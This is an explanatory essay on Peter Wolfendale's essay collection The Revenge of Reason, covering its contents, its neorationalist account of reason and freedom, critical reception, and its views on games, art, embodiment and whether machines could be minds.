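# Peter Wolfendale's "The Revenge of Reason": contents, arguments and reception

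## What the book is, what it contains and who has discussed it

*The Revenge of Reason* is a collection of essays and dialogues by the British philosopher Peter Wolfendale. Urbanomic, a small press for philosophy and theory, published it in October 2025. Wolfendale wrote the pieces between 2010 and 2025, and they cover metaphysics, logic, the philosophy of mind, politics, art and games. The central claim is that reason is the capacity to revise any rule of thought, and that freedom is the same capacity applied to how people live. In *The Revenge of Reason is here!*, the blog post announcing the book, Wolfendale conceded that it might not contain "a fully articulated philosophical system", but offered it as the outline of a worldview.

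Wolfendale lives in the North East of England and works outside academia. He had no background in philosophy when he began studying it. In Peattie and Wolfendale's *Philosophy and Normativity*, one of the book's dialogues, he recalls first getting interested in Karl Popper's philosophy of science, on which a theory is scientific only if observation could refute it. He then sided with Popper's critics Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend, before settling on a position close to that of Imre Lakatos, who had tried to combine the two sides. He still calls this early encounter with fallibilism, the view that any belief may turn out to be wrong, formative. He trained at Warwick, where he edited *Varia*, an issue of the university's philosophy journal *Pli*, and wrote his thesis on the question of Being in Martin Heidegger.

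His first book, *Object-Oriented Philosophy: The Noumenon's New Clothes* (2014), is a long attack on object-oriented ontology, Graham Harman's theory that the world consists of objects whose inner reality is never fully available to anything else. The book made him some enemies. In *Objects and Objections*, a conversation with Wolfendale that Urbanomic published about the controversy, the interviewer suggested that readers might take the critique as a "disciplinary injunction" against literary theorists and architects simply picking up an ontology (a theory of what there is) and using it, because an ontology first needs an epistemology (a theory of knowledge). The same demand motivates the metaphysics essays in the second book.

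Between the two books, Wolfendale published mostly online. In *Artificial reason*, a review for *Radical Philosophy*, Newson (2026) reports that Wolfendale lost his post when the philosophy department at Newcastle University collapsed, and that most of his work over the past decade has circulated as blog posts and social media threads. Many entries on his blog, *Deontologistics*, began on Twitter, where one thread, on the French philosopher François Laruelle, ran to more than 300 posts. Wolfendale attributes the long gap between books to bipolar disorder, other health problems, irregular employment and some bad choices. Several pieces in the collection had existed for years only as drafts or talks, and he was glad that people could at last cite them properly.

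### Neorationalism

Urbanomic presents the book as a statement of neorationalism. In his blog post *On Neorationalism*, Wolfendale (2018) says he did not coin the word. He says other people applied it to him, Ray Brassier, Reza Negarestani and "numerous fellow travellers", none of whom had consciously chosen or defined it. He then proposes a retrospective definition, according to which neorationalists reject all rational intuition in the name of reason.

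A rational intuition, in the traditional sense, is a truth that someone grasps by thought alone, without inferring it from anything else. Descartes gave the examples that he exists and that a triangle has three sides. He, Leibniz and Spinoza all allowed reason to start from some truths of this kind. Wolfendale shares their confidence in reason but rejects these starting points. He denies that people have any faculty that gives them rational knowledge directly. "Reason is not what you think it is", he writes, and he also denies that people can directly see how it works or where its limits lie.

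His evidence comes from twentieth-century logic. It had seemed obvious that for every property there is a set of the things that have it. Bertrand Russell refuted this by showing that a set of all sets that are not members of themselves would be a member of itself if and only if it were not. Kurt Gödel then proved that any consistent formal system with a checkable list of axioms and enough arithmetic contains arithmetical statements that it can neither prove nor refute. Alan Turing defined mechanical computation exactly and used the definition to prove that no general procedure can settle every question about what computations will do. Wolfendale reads this history as one in which logicians used reason to prove its own limits, and those limits then became a starting point for building reasoning processes outside the human brain.

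The history supports his second denial better than his first. Russell's paradox refutes a principle that had looked self-evident, which is good evidence that people lack a reliable view of reason's structure, but not that they lack a faculty of rational intuition. A defender of intuition can say that it is fallible, as eyesight is, and that a reader who follows Russell's proof still has to see that each step holds. Wolfendale's implied answer is that reasoning is "something that is done", by people or by other processes, and that mathematicians can study it from outside. On this view, a step in a proof is good because it conforms to a rule that a machine could check, whether or not anyone sees that it holds. This is a serious reply, but it does not explain what makes the rule a good one.

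The 2018 post also distinguishes neorationalism from materialism that aims to disenchant. Wolfendale expects mathematics to reveal "the wonders of your computational soul", and he thinks this kind of self-knowledge will enlarge human freedom. He does not expect brain science to expose the self as an illusion. According to *Peter Wolfendale*, a biography by his publisher, Urbanomic, he sees himself as a "heretical" follower of Plato, an unorthodox one of Kant and a "minimalist" one of Hegel, though the plain label of rationalist suits him just as well.

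### Publication and the contents list

The book's length, price and prefaces changed before it was printed. On its page for *The Revenge of Reason*, Urbanomic first announced a 308-page paperback at £20, with prefaces by Brassier and Negarestani. The publisher now lists 440 pages at £24.99, with a preface by Brassier alone, and also sells Urbanomic's *Revenge of Reason E-Book* at £9.99. The American trade listing, Penguin Random House's *The Revenge of Reason*, still credits both men with a foreword. Publication dates also vary by market. Massive Bookshop's *The Revenge of Reason*, a US shop's listing, gives 13 January 2026.

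The fullest contents list in circulation is on the German bookseller Schweitzer Online's page for *The Revenge of Reason*. The page has the correct page count, but it gives the expected publication date as "approx. on 23. December 2025" and credits the foreword to both Brassier and Negarestani, so its information probably comes from trade data that predate the final version. The list is certainly incomplete, because it omits "Why Does Anything Matter?", an essay that Newson quotes and that Urbanomic has excerpted as a chapter of the book. Under the opening part, the list has only the words "Prometheanism", "Inhumanism" and "Enlightenment", which look more like themes than titles.

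Urbanomic's numbered online excerpts help to fill the gap. "Prometheanism and Rationalism" is 5, "The Reformatting of Homo Sapiens" is 6 and "Why Does Anything Matter?" is 9. The dialogues are 11, 12 and 13, and "Essay on Transcendental Realism" is 16. Wolfendale's announcement describes an opening "sequence of 5 essays", which would fit numbers 5 to 9, with 10 and 14 as title pages for the next two parts. If so, the titles of two opening essays, numbers 7 and 8, are still unconfirmed, and only the printed contents page can settle them. The bookseller's list is more credible for the later parts, because it includes essays on the subjects Newson mentions in a review of the finished book: aesthetic theory, "transcendental logic", the metaphysics of Gilles Deleuze and the functional theory of mind.

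### The opening essays and the dialogues

Wolfendale wrote the five opening essays over about ten years, and he says together they give a neorationalist account of mind, agency, selfhood and value. Urbanomic's excerpt from *Prometheanism and Rationalism* begins with Francis Fukuyama's claim that history had ended in liberal democracy, and with Mark Fisher's "capitalist realism", the condition in which people cannot imagine anything after capitalism. Wolfendale thinks this condition is starting to break down. He attributes little of this to the financial crisis, which he takes to show how well capitalist realism absorbs shocks, and more to self-reinforcing tendencies whose effects no one will be able to treat as normal for long. The essay is the book's main statement of Prometheanism, the view that no feature of nature or society is a fixed limit on what people may try to change.

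"The Reformatting of Homo Sapiens" concerns the word "we". In Urbanomic's excerpt, Wolfendale observes that nobody knows whether the ability to say "we" arose once or many times, or when people first used it for an ideal community wider than any actual group. Names such as "man" and "humanity" later replaced that abstract "we" and acquired descriptions and norms. He asks whether to replace these names or find a new use for them. An earlier text of the essay, Wolfendale (2018), opens in almost the same words, and the journal *Angelaki* published a version in 2019. The abstract of the *Angelaki* version places his "rationalist inhumanism" between the rival positions of critical posthumanists, who want to break with humanism entirely, and transhumanists, who adopt parts of it uncritically. By inhumanism he means the view that what matters in humanity is its capacity for reason and self-revision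 rather than its animal nature.

In "Why Does Anything Matter?", Wolfendale starts from the fact that people care about things, from breakfast to geopolitics, and asks what explains and justifies that care. In Urbanomic's excerpt, he divides the problem into an impersonal question, why things have value, and a personal one, why life has meaning. He then separates the value of objects, events and states from the rightness of actions.

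Three dialogues follow. In a short piece for the website Rorotoko, also titled *The Revenge of Reason*, Wolfendale (2026) recommends that new readers start with them and work outward, because he thinks conversation brings out philosophical issues at a better pace. In "Philosophy and Normativity" he talks with Kai Peattie about norms, meaning standards of what is correct or required, and about his debt to the American philosopher Robert Brandom. Morgan and Wolfendale's *Artificial Bodies and The Promise of Abstraction* is about embodiment, the idea that thinking depends on having a body. It had already appeared on the website of the magazine *The Philosopher* (Wolfendale, 2021) and then in the anthology *What Matters Most* (Wolfendale, 2024). The last dialogue, Alonso Trillo, Poliks and Wolfendale's *Incarnation*, ranges more widely and begins with the question of whether an artificial intelligence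 would need a body of flesh.

### Physis, Logos and Ethos

The remaining essays fall into three parts with Greek names. Physis, or nature, contains the essays on metaphysics. "Metaphysics and the Question of Being" shares its subject with Wolfendale's thesis. Heidegger held that philosophers had argued for centuries about which things exist and had forgotten to ask what it means for anything to be. In the thesis, Wolfendale aimed to separate this criticism from phenomenology, the method Heidegger used to pursue it.

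"Essay on Transcendental Realism" is among the oldest pieces in the book. Realists in metaphysics try to describe the world as it is in itself. In Urbanomic's excerpt from *Essay on Transcendental Realism*, Wolfendale argues that they fail for a reason more basic than getting the description wrong, which is that they have no clear idea of what calling something "real" amounts to. Two philosophers may accept exactly the same arithmetic and still disagree about whether numbers really exist, and it is hard to say what "really" adds. He therefore works through a series of disputes between realists and their opponents in order to find out what is at stake in them. "Transcendental" is Immanuel Kant's word for inquiry into the conditions that make knowledge possible, so the title describes a realism that begins with those conditions. (Kant himself used "transcendental realism" for a position he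 rejected.)

A paper on the subject was already on Wolfendale's blog in May 2010. Another blogger, in *Wolfendale on transcendental realism* (2010), praised him for challenging people who saw only four options: naive realism, on which the world is much as it seems; idealism, on which it depends on mind; correlationism, on which people can know the world only in its relation to thought; and speculative realism, a movement of the 2000s that tried to escape correlationism. The manuscript on PhilArchive, also called *Essay on Transcendental Realism*, has nearly the same opening as the chapter. One can object that physicists established the existence of atoms without a prior theory of reality. This objection has some force against a ban on doing ontology first, but less against Wolfendale's narrower complaint about philosophers, who often still disagree over what is real when they agree on all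 the physics.

The third metaphysics essay, "Ariadne's Thread", is about time, possibility and individual things in Deleuze's work. The bookseller's version of the subtitle includes the word "Individualism", probably a mistake for "individuation", Deleuze's term for the process by which a thing becomes the particular thing it is.

Logos, meaning reason or speech, contains three essays on thought and its objects. "The Greatest Mistake" argues that Hegel's idealism fails, meaning his view that reality has a conceptual structure which thought can eventually grasp completely. Wolfendale takes much from Hegel, including the form of his own fallibilism, but this essay shows where he disagrees with him.

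"Is There a TV in my Head?" challenges the picture of perception as a show on an inner screen. The standard objection is that someone inside would have to watch the screen, and that viewer's perception would need explaining in turn. A functional account avoids this problem by tying what a mental state represents to its role in the whole system. The subtitle also mentions the Myth of the Given, Wilfrid Sellars's name for the mistaken idea that bare experience can justify beliefs without drawing on any concepts or other knowledge. Sellars's position parallels neorationalism, since he denied the senses the kind of independent authority that Wolfendale denies to intellectual insight.

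"Copernicanism Without Correlationism" returns to Kant, who compared himself to Copernicus for proposing that objects must conform to the conditions of human knowledge. Many readers have concluded from this that people can never know things as they are apart from those conditions. As his title indicates, Wolfendale wants to keep Kant's inquiry into the conditions of knowledge but reject that conclusion.

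Ethos, or character and way of life, is the most varied part. "Technocracy and Classless Society" is the political essay, and its title pairs rule by experts with the traditional goal of socialism. "The Artist's Brain at Work" and "Art and Value" are about art. "What's in a Game?" is about what games are, an old puzzle in philosophy because Ludwig Wittgenstein used "game" as his example of a word whose instances share no single common feature. The last essay, "Not So Humble Pie", is about food. Newson mentions that Wolfendale argues against vegetarianism somewhere in the book, and this essay is the most likely place. The book ends with a glossary and a guide to the blog.

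### Reviews and interviews

There has been little discussion of the book so far, and Wolfendale takes part in most of it. The earliest is *Pete Wolfendale* (Bashir, 2024), an episode of *The Gradient Podcast* from 8 August 2024, more than a year before the book was published. The interview lasts nearly three hours and covers selections from the book, metaphysics, AI and the flaws Wolfendale finds in longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a central moral priority.

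Georgie Newson's four-page review in the Winter 2026 issue of *Radical Philosophy* appears to be the only substantial independent assessment in print. Newson admires the book's ambition but doubts its politics, and engages closely with the argument, despite dating Wolfendale's first book to 2019, five years too late. The philosophy podcast *Acid Horizon* discussed the book in March 2026. That spring Wolfendale also wrote three short pieces for Rorotoko, a site that invites authors to present their own work by answering standard prompts. The first, "The Revenge of Reason" (Wolfendale 2026), dates from 20 March and is his most compact summary of the book. The second followed on 13 April, and the third, in which he advises readers to begin with the dialogues, on 10 May.

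## Reason as the power to revise, and freedom as its practical side

Wolfendale's argument about freedom begins as an argument about knowledge. In the first of his Rorotoko pieces, he denies that reason builds on foundations, meaning beliefs exempt from challenge, and he treats institutions the same way. Even the way schools examine their pupils cannot be exempt from challenge, because the world and a society's priorities change.

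Wolfendale then extends the point from thinking to living, which he considers his most original contribution. If people can challenge any belief, they can also challenge any desire, priority, principle or project. Someone who can do this has autonomy, the capacity to choose and revise their own goals. They also have a self, which Wolfendale thinks they build by asking who they are and why they do what they do.

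Wolfendale's claim that people can revise anything requires only that they can question any one belief while relying on others, which they may question later. They need not be able to revise everything at once. Otto Neurath compared inquirers to sailors who have to rebuild their ship at sea, standing on some planks while they replace others.

The rules of reasoning are a harder case. Someone who drops a belief because it conflicts with another is relying on the rule that conflicting beliefs cannot both stand. She can revise that rule too, to some extent, since logicians have built systems in which a contradiction does not imply every other statement, as it does in classical logic. But Hilary Putnam argued in 1978 that it would never be rational to give up one very weak principle, that not every statement is both true and false. Someone who accepted every statement together with its denial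 would have no reason left to revise anything. If Putnam is right, revision has at least one fixed condition. Wolfendale could accept that without returning to foundations, because nobody can derive physics or ethics from such a weak principle. The same difficulty is more serious in his ethics.

### Kant, Brandom and the route from language to freedom

Newson describes the account of freedom as "self-consciously Kantian". For Kant, a free will gives itself its own law. On Newson's reading, Wolfendale allows that many systems solve problems intelligently, but counts a system as autonomous only if it chooses which problems to solve. Wolfendale explains the Kantian idea in Glass Bead's *Castalian Games*, an earlier essay on Hermann Hesse's novel *The Glass Bead Game*. Freedom in this sense is the ability to act on reasons without being controlled by arbitrary power or impulse. Having many options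 is not enough. For example, a smoker who can choose from forty brands but can't quit has little freedom.

Kant also thought that reason fixes the law's content permanently and for every rational being. Wolfendale keeps Kant's idea of self-legislation but leaves almost all of the law's content open to revision.

Wolfendale takes his account of reasons from Robert Brandom's inferentialism, the view that a claim's meaning lies in what follows from it and what counts as a reason for it. Someone who calls a scarf scarlet commits herself to its being red, rules out its being green, and gives her listeners the right to ask how she knows. Brandom pictures reasoning as a social game of giving and asking for reasons, in which the players keep track of what each has claimed and whether they were entitled to claim it. Logical words such as "if" and "not" let the players state, and so argue about, inferences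 they had been making without noticing. In its profile of Wolfendale, the New Centre, an online school, credits him with a "nuanced commitment" to both inferentialism and this view of logic, called logical expressivism.

The same game covers action. Suppose a nurse promises to visit her sister on Sunday and then accepts a Sunday shift. She cannot keep both commitments, and she may not notice until someone points it out. She then has to break one or find a colleague who will swap, and others can ask her to justify what she does. According to Newson, Brandom follows Kant in thinking that people make the "I" by saying "I should", and follows Hegel in thinking that they can do this only with others.

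In Newson's summary, language makes reason possible, reason makes normativity possible, and normativity makes autonomy possible. Language lets people state their beliefs and aims and work out the consequences. Reason is the use of this ability to find and remove inconsistencies. Normativity comes in when people represent how the world should be as well as how it is, and someone who can ask what she ought to want can change her goals. Newson adds that because language is infinitely extendable, revision never has to stop at a final belief or goal.

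That last inference is missing a premise. A person can form new sentences forever without questioning a given assumption, just as she can count forever without doubting arithmetic. Wolfendale also needs to say that speakers can talk about their own rules, including the rules of talking. He can easily add this, because human languages do allow it.

Whether reason or normativity comes first is a harder question. For Brandom, an inference is already correct or incorrect, so reasoning presupposes norms and cannot be what first produces them. He answers that norms exist in the way people correct one another before anyone has words for them. Reasoning adds explicit claims about what people ought to do. This fits Wolfendale's comment that norms are "not metaphysically mysterious", and his aim of neither idealising them nor rejecting them all, as a nihilist would.

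### A self made by revision

Wolfendale's example of self-revision is Jonathan Gorard, a mathematical physicist who described his own experience on Twitter. As Wolfendale retells it, Gorard had always been the smartest person in the room and had learned easily. Then he struggled with a hard problem and took it to another student on his course, who saw the solution immediately. Realising that he was not "that guy" freed Gorard from the expectation that he would pursue pure mathematics, and he could work on applied problems that he found more interesting.

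His plan for his life had rested on a belief about his own ability, and when he gave up the belief he could reconsider the plan. He kept his interest in mathematics and used it to decide what to do next, so he did not question everything. He began to reflect on his values because he met an obstacle.

Wolfendale denies that people have an authentic core that they only need to uncover, and the example is awkward for him. Gorard *found out* that another student was quicker, and he may well have preferred applied problems before that day. A believer in authenticity would say that he had uncovered his real interests underneath other people's expectations. Wolfendale's best answer is that such facts do not settle what to do about them. Another student could have learned the same things and resolved to work twice as hard, or stayed in pure mathematics with lower expectations. Gorard already had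 his talents and tastes, but he still had to decide how much they should count. On this reading, people construct themselves by ranking and endorsing what they find, which is a more modest and believable idea than making a self from nothing.

### Emotion, the body and other people

Critics often complain that rationalism neglects feeling, the body and collective life. Wolfendale took up these complaints in a May 2016 talk, "Prometheanism and Rationalism", a title he later used for one of the book's opening essays. In the abstract published by Goldsmiths (2016), he promised a minimal picture of the capacities that reasoning involves, followed by an account of what reason is not. He attributed the complaints to misunderstandings that he did not explain there, but his other work indicates how he would reply.

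Wolfendale thinks part of the trouble is that people confuse reason with its imitations. In his 2018 post on neorationalism, he wrote, "Reason is not rationalisation. Reason is not reasonable". To rationalise is to find respectable grounds for what one wanted anyway, and people often call a view reasonable when it merely suits their own circle. Someone who distrusts reason because of these habits does not disagree with Wolfendale, who distrusts the habits too.

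Emotion has a place in Wolfendale's account. People have conflicting motives, and they often begin to revise them when they discover that they cannot satisfy them all. Someone with no desires would have nothing to revise. This answers the charge that rationalists want to be rid of feeling, but some critics make a different objection, that feelings are a way of finding out what matters. A person can learn through grief how much a friendship was worth. Wolfendale can treat grief as evidence, open to correction like any other, but it is less clear that the person could have learned the same thing by reasoning alone.

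In his dialogue with Morgan, Wolfendale separates two issues about the body. Cognitive scientists want to explain how people find their way around the world, while political and social theorists ask which aspects of life people should value. Defenders of embodiment think that Plato, Descartes and their heirs gave "the life of the mind" too large a role in both. The distinction helps Wolfendale because a scientist could show that thinking depends heavily on the body without showing that people must accept the goals their bodies give them.

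The charge of neglecting collective life is the weakest of the three, since Wolfendale adopts Brandom's view that reasoning is social from the start. In *Castalian Games* he also adopts Hegel's idea that institutions can increase individual freedom while restricting some actions. For example, taxes reduce what people can spend on themselves, but they pay for shared services that let people do things they otherwise couldn't.

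### "Why Does Anything Matter?"

If people can revise every goal, it may seem that nothing is binding on them. Newson thinks Wolfendale comes close to a kind of existentialism here, in which people are radically free and their moral commitments are essentially arbitrary, but then turns away from it in the essay "Why Does Anything Matter?". In a passage Newson quotes, Wolfendale writes, "The only thing that matters necessarily is that something must matter". He infers that all people, whatever they want, should care about their own freedom and that of others, and should promote its "unconstrained evolution".

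This is a large conclusion to draw from one sentence. In the reconstruction below, premise 1 comes from Wolfendale's Rorotoko summary, and steps 4, 7 and 9 follow the passage in the essay. The argument also needs the premises marked "supplied", or something close to them, but they are not his.

1. An autonomous agent can revise any particular desire, principle or project.
2. So no particular desire, principle or project matters necessarily, meaning to every agent whatever she happens to want. (Supplied.)
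3. An agent cannot revise her way to caring about nothing, because to choose at all she must treat something as a reason. (Supplied.)
4. So the only thing that matters necessarily is that something must matter.
5. Something can matter to an agent, in the full sense, only if she is free to judge and revise what matters. (Supplied.)
6. Anyone who must value something must also value what makes valuing possible. (Supplied.)
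7. So every agent should care about her own freedom.
8. Her freedom matters because of what freedom is, and its being hers makes no difference. (Supplied.)
9. So every agent should care about everyone's freedom, and promote it.

The step from 3 to 4 infers that something has value from the fact that agents cannot avoid it. Every conversation takes place in some language, but it does not follow that speakers must value language. David Enoch makes a similar objection to philosophers who derive morality from the nature of agency. Even if nobody can stop being an agent, he argues, we can still ask why anyone should care about being a good one. Premise 5 is also doubtful, because a fanatic who cannot question his cause still cares about it intensely. Wolfendale could reply that the fanatic is merely driven, and that a cause matters in the full sense only to someone who can ask whether it deserves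 to. That use of "matters" is defensible, but it makes freedom part of the word's meaning before the argument has shown that freedom is valuable.

The argument is weakest at premise 8, which supports the step to other people's freedom. A serious chess player must care about winning, but she need not want her opponent to win. Similarly, an agent might have to value her own freedom but not a stranger's. Alan Gewirth tried to close a similar gap in the 1970s by arguing that anyone who claims a right to freedom because she is an agent must grant the same right to every other agent. His critics replied that she need not claim a right at all. She can say that she needs her freedom, and admit that others need theirs, without thinking that either need gives the other party a reason to do anything.

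Brandom's social account of reason offers another argument for a duty to others. If a person can hold commitments only when other people hold her to them, she needs some free partners in reasoning. Wolfendale also writes, in a passage Newson quotes, that self-transformation is "to some extent mediated by" people's collective capacity for it. But this supports a duty to a community, not to everyone. The citizens of ancient Athens, for example, gave reasons to one another for generations while they kept slaves.

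Wolfendale could also deny that the argument starts from one agent's point of view. If "something must matter" answers the essay's impersonal question of why things have value, the claim concerns everyone from the beginning, and premise 8 needs no further support. But then premise 3 no longer supports the claim, because premise 3 is about what a particular agent cannot stop doing. The argument seems to need the personal sense of "matter" to start and the impersonal sense to reach its conclusion.

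Even a successful derivation might yield something other than a duty to promote freedom. Smith's *The Ethics of Agency* (2025) also starts from agency but arrives at two moral principles that people have to weigh against each other. One resembles a consequentialist principle, which requires people to bring about good results. The other resembles a deontological principle, which limits what people may do to one another even for the sake of good results. Without such limits, a duty to promote freedom could require locking up one innocent person to free five.

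### Newson's objections

Newson reads the essay as imposing a categorical imperative to maximise freedom. She finds this paradoxical because it would mean that people are not free to give up their freedom, and that they have a final goal after all, which is to keep revising their goals forever.

The best reply that Wolfendale's premises allow starts from the difference between what people can do and what they have reason to do. Someone can hand her life over to a cult, but she cannot give a good reason for making the decision permanent, because any reason she gives might be mistaken and she would have destroyed her ability to find out. John Stuart Mill similarly argued that liberty does not include the freedom to sell oneself into slavery. The reply is compatible with marriage vows, careers and other partial commitments, since people who make them can still ask whether they were right.

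It does not remove the whole difficulty. Either people may revise the duty to promote freedom, in which case it does not bind them necessarily, or they may not, in which case one principle is exempt from revision. Wolfendale could say that this principle is a condition of revising anything, like Putnam's minimal principle of logic. But he derives an ethics from his principle, which nobody does from Putnam's, so freedom functions very much like a foundation in his moral theory.

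Newson also objects that maximising freedom, like maximising utility, merely renames what older ethical theories called "the good". She notes that Wolfendale himself finds his position "surprisingly similar to utilitarianism". One can answer on his behalf that freedom is a more definite idea than the good. If a drug made people permanently content and unable to question their lives, a utilitarian who counts only happiness would have a reason to hand it out, whereas Wolfendale would have a reason to ban it, so his principle is more than a new name. But her objection still has force when people have to compare freedoms. A ban on a religion restricts far fewer actions each day than a city's traffic lights do, yet almost everyone would say that the ban takes away more freedom, because they think worship matters more than crossing the road without waiting. If every such comparison depends on a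 prior view of what is worth doing, then Wolfendale's principle relies heavily on an idea of the good.

The likeness to utilitarianism also raises the question of whether people should create more free beings, as some utilitarians think they should create more happy ones. William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future*, argues against the intuition that bringing new people into existence is neither better nor worse. Wolfendale (2022) called one of MacAskill's arguments "truly, characteristically bad" in a Twitter thread, *practical reasoning*, but rejecting an argument does not commit him to the intuition it was aimed at. The phrase "unconstrained evolution" suggests that he cares more about how freedom develops than about how many people have it, but a principle of promoting freedom needs a clear answer on whether to create more free beings.

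### Games, art and beauty

In "What's in a Game?", Wolfendale applies his idea of freedom to the problem of defining a game, which he says people have been failing to solve for over a century. His answer, as he gives it in the second Rorotoko piece, is that games are artworks whose medium is freedom. People cannot choose what options they have in ordinary life, but when they play a game they make a small world inside the world and decide what options it will contain. He includes board games and card games as well as video games, and he thinks studying them can teach people a good deal about choice and about what it is to be a person.

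In *Castalian Games*, Wolfendale rejects the suggestion, found in the classic studies of play, that freedom and creativity are opposed to reason. Johan Huizinga thought the drive to play was irrational, and Roger Caillois contrasted free improvisation with the discipline of rules. Wolfendale argues that a player's freedom amounts to more than choosing the boot or the dog in Monopoly only if the game gives the player reasons to prefer one move to another. For those reasons to be more than extra rules, the player must also be uncertain where the moves will lead. Players of noughts and crosses lose that uncertainty once they have learned the complete strategy. Chess masters show enormous ingenuity in pursuing a fixed goal, which Wolfendale takes as evidence that creativity does not compete with reason.

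But chess raises a problem for his definition. Autonomy is the capacity to choose one's goals, but a chess player accepts checkmate as her goal and works out how to reach it, which by Wolfendale's own standards is problem-solving. Bernard Suits's definition of playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles fits chess more easily, though it fits make-believe less well. Wolfendale's account works best for games in which players tell a story together and their preferences change as it unfolds, a case he mentions in the Hesse essay. For chess, he could say that the freedom lies in designing the game, deciding to play it, and caring about elegance as well as victory.

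Wolfendale's idea of freedom also shapes his view of art. In the essay on Hesse, he connects beauty with freedom through Hegel, who valued art because it makes people conscious of their own freedom, for instance through the emotional range of a song or the moral conflicts of a tragedy. The scholars of Castalia, the province in Hesse's novel, think art has nothing more to teach them and have stopped making it. Instead they play an elaborate game that might link a Bach fugue to a configuration of the stars. Joseph Knecht becomes master of the game, then resigns after seeing that Castalia depends on political and historical conditions that its scholars ignore. Wolfendale concludes that the life of the mind keeps its unconditional value, which he calls Beauty, but that in practice people must give priority to the conditions that make it possible, which he calls Right.

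This conclusion suggests a better answer to Newson than the passage she quotes. People could have a duty to secure freedom first because other valuable things depend on it, without freedom being the only good. But if beauty has unconditional value, it is harder to see why the only thing that matters necessarily is that something must matter. Wolfendale could reconcile the two claims by treating beauty as freedom in a form that people can perceive. A sunset is hard to explain this way because nobody made it and it expresses nobody's freedom. Kant's theory of beauty, which Wolfendale mentions in the same essay, would help him because it locates the freedom in the observer, whose imagination and understanding play freely together.

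## Minds, bodies and machines

Wolfendale defines freedom so that anything that can choose and revise its own goals is free, including a machine. He thinks such machines are possible because he accepts computationalism, the view that minds are computational processes, which could in principle run on something other than a brain. Newson thinks Wolfendale underplays how radical this is. Philosophers often equate computation with mechanism, and mechanism with determinism, whereas Wolfendale thinks freedom itself is computational.

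### Computation without hardware and software

People often explain computationalism by comparing the brain to hardware and the mind to software. In the last of his Rorotoko pieces, Wolfendale calls this "a bad metaphor" because it comes from familiar devices rather than the mathematical theory of computation.

He says more about that theory in Deontologistics' *Computation and its Connotations*, his review of *Language Machines*, Leif Weatherby's book about the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Turing defined computation with an abstract machine that moves from one state to another, while Alonzo Church defined it with expressions and rules for rewriting them. Both definitions cover exactly the same functions but describe the process of computing differently, and Wolfendale concludes that a process is distinct from its purpose. Engineers who build a payment system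 begin with a purpose, state it in words and write a program to serve it. With a neural network, they fix an architecture, and training then changes the function that the network computes, so nobody writes down the rule it ends up following. The software metaphor suits the payment system, but a brain that learns is more like the network.

Wolfendale also thinks that a computational process capable of mathematical discovery could not only derive theorems from fixed axioms, because Gödel showed that it would always miss some truths. It would also have to run without a set end point, interact with its surroundings and modify itself. But counting more kinds of process as computation makes it less informative to say that the mind is computational. A river delta, for example, also changes its own shape as it interacts with its surroundings. Wolfendale could exclude the delta by requiring a mind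 to represent something, but he would then need a good theory of representation as well as one of computation.

Others reject the metaphor and reach a conclusion that suits him less. According to SelfAwarePatterns' blog post *Biological computation and the nature of software* (2025), a recent paper agrees that the brain computes and has no clean division between software and hardware. The paper adds that the brain mixes digital with analogue computing, and that metabolism and limited energy shape what it does. If this is right, nobody can copy a mind out of a brain, because there is no separate program to copy.

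Wolfendale answers this in the review. He imagines one network that estimates the weight of objects in videos, another that generates videos of heavier or lighter objects, and people who judge weight by looking and lifting. Their internal workings may have little in common, but they can share the concept of weight if they all conform to the same inference, that the heavier of two things is harder to move, other things being equal. So a machine could share people's concepts without running a copy of anyone's brain. The argument is persuasive for concepts, but it's harder to see how a pattern of inference could capture what pain feels like.

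### The body as a mystery

Many philosophers and cognitive scientists think a mind needs a living body. Wolfendale says in the same Rorotoko piece that they "confer a mystery on the body that almost becomes sacralized". He makes this criticism in the book's dialogue with Anthony Morgan.

As Morgan and Wolfendale discuss, theorists of embodiment have a good case about how human minds work. Making tea in an unfamiliar kitchen is more typical of human problem-solving than proving that there are infinitely many primes, and people may learn geometry only because they first learned to point and turn around. Wolfendale objects when these theorists extend their claims to how any mind must work. For example, people locate sounds with a mental shortcut that depends on the distance between their ears. It doesn't follow that all thinking consists of shortcuts, or that a mind without ears couldn't understand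 sound.

Wolfendale suspects that "meat" has become a symbol of authenticity. When people insist on it, they are thinking of touch, mortality, suffering and other things they associate with a real life, but they have not shown that thought depends on flesh. In the excerpt from "Incarnation", a conversation with Alonso Trillo and colleagues, he distinguishes vitalists, who think living matter is special, from phenomenologists, who care about the "lived body", the body as people experience it when they act. He complains that people often blur the two ideas, and asks whether the lived body is supposed to include the spleen.

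Some parts of the biological body, such as the spleen, are not part of the lived body, because nobody is aware of them in that way. The lived body can also extend beyond biology. If an experimenter hides someone's hand and strokes it in time with a visible rubber one, the person starts to feel that the rubber hand is theirs. Wolfendale thinks a good prosthetic hand can become part of the lived body, and he notes that an experienced pool player feels the ball at the tip of the cue. He distinguishes three things that a human body provides: something physical for the mind to run on, causal contact with an environment, and an immediate practical grip on it. These could be provided separately, as when a brain in one place might control an android in another.

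His mathematical example is weaker. Smale's theorem implies that a sphere can be turned inside out without creasing if its surface can pass through itself. At first nobody could picture how, but several mathematicians, including Bernard Morin, who was blind, found a way. Wolfendale sees no reason why humans, aliens and AIs could not collaborate in the same way. But Morin had hands and a lifetime's experience of solid objects, so the example shows only that this kind of geometry doesn't depend on sight.

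A bigger gap is that Wolfendale's three functions of the body do not include supplying needs. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who inspired both groups of critics, argued that intelligence requires needs as well as a body, because needs determine what matters in a situation. Wolfendale himself holds that people begin to revise their goals when their desires conflict, so a machine with no desires might be extremely clever but never begin to revise its goals.

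### Competence without goals

Wolfendale accepts that a machine could be like this. He separates theoretical competence from practical autonomy in "Turing and Hegel". This was a Twitter thread that he republished on the blog where he later posted *The Revenge of Reason is here!*, and it does not appear in the bookseller's list of the book's contents.

A machine passes a Turing test if people conversing with it can't tell it from a human being. Wolfendale thinks people discussing such tests confuse whether a machine is competent with whether it is a person. He imagines an automated call-centre agent that can discuss anything a caller brings up, better than the best human worker. Two such agents could negotiate with each other indefinitely on behalf of the systems they represent, and neither would have any priorities of its own. They would lack a self, which he describes as a representation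 of who one is and wants to be that organises one's drives into preferences and projects.

Following Hegel, Wolfendale thinks persons recognise one another as selves. Two persons can predict each other well enough to keep a conversation going, but neither can fully predict where it will lead. Unpredictability alone is a poor sign of autonomy, since a random number generator is very unpredictable and a loyal friend is fairly predictable. The important point must be that persons can change their aims for reasons that come up as they talk.

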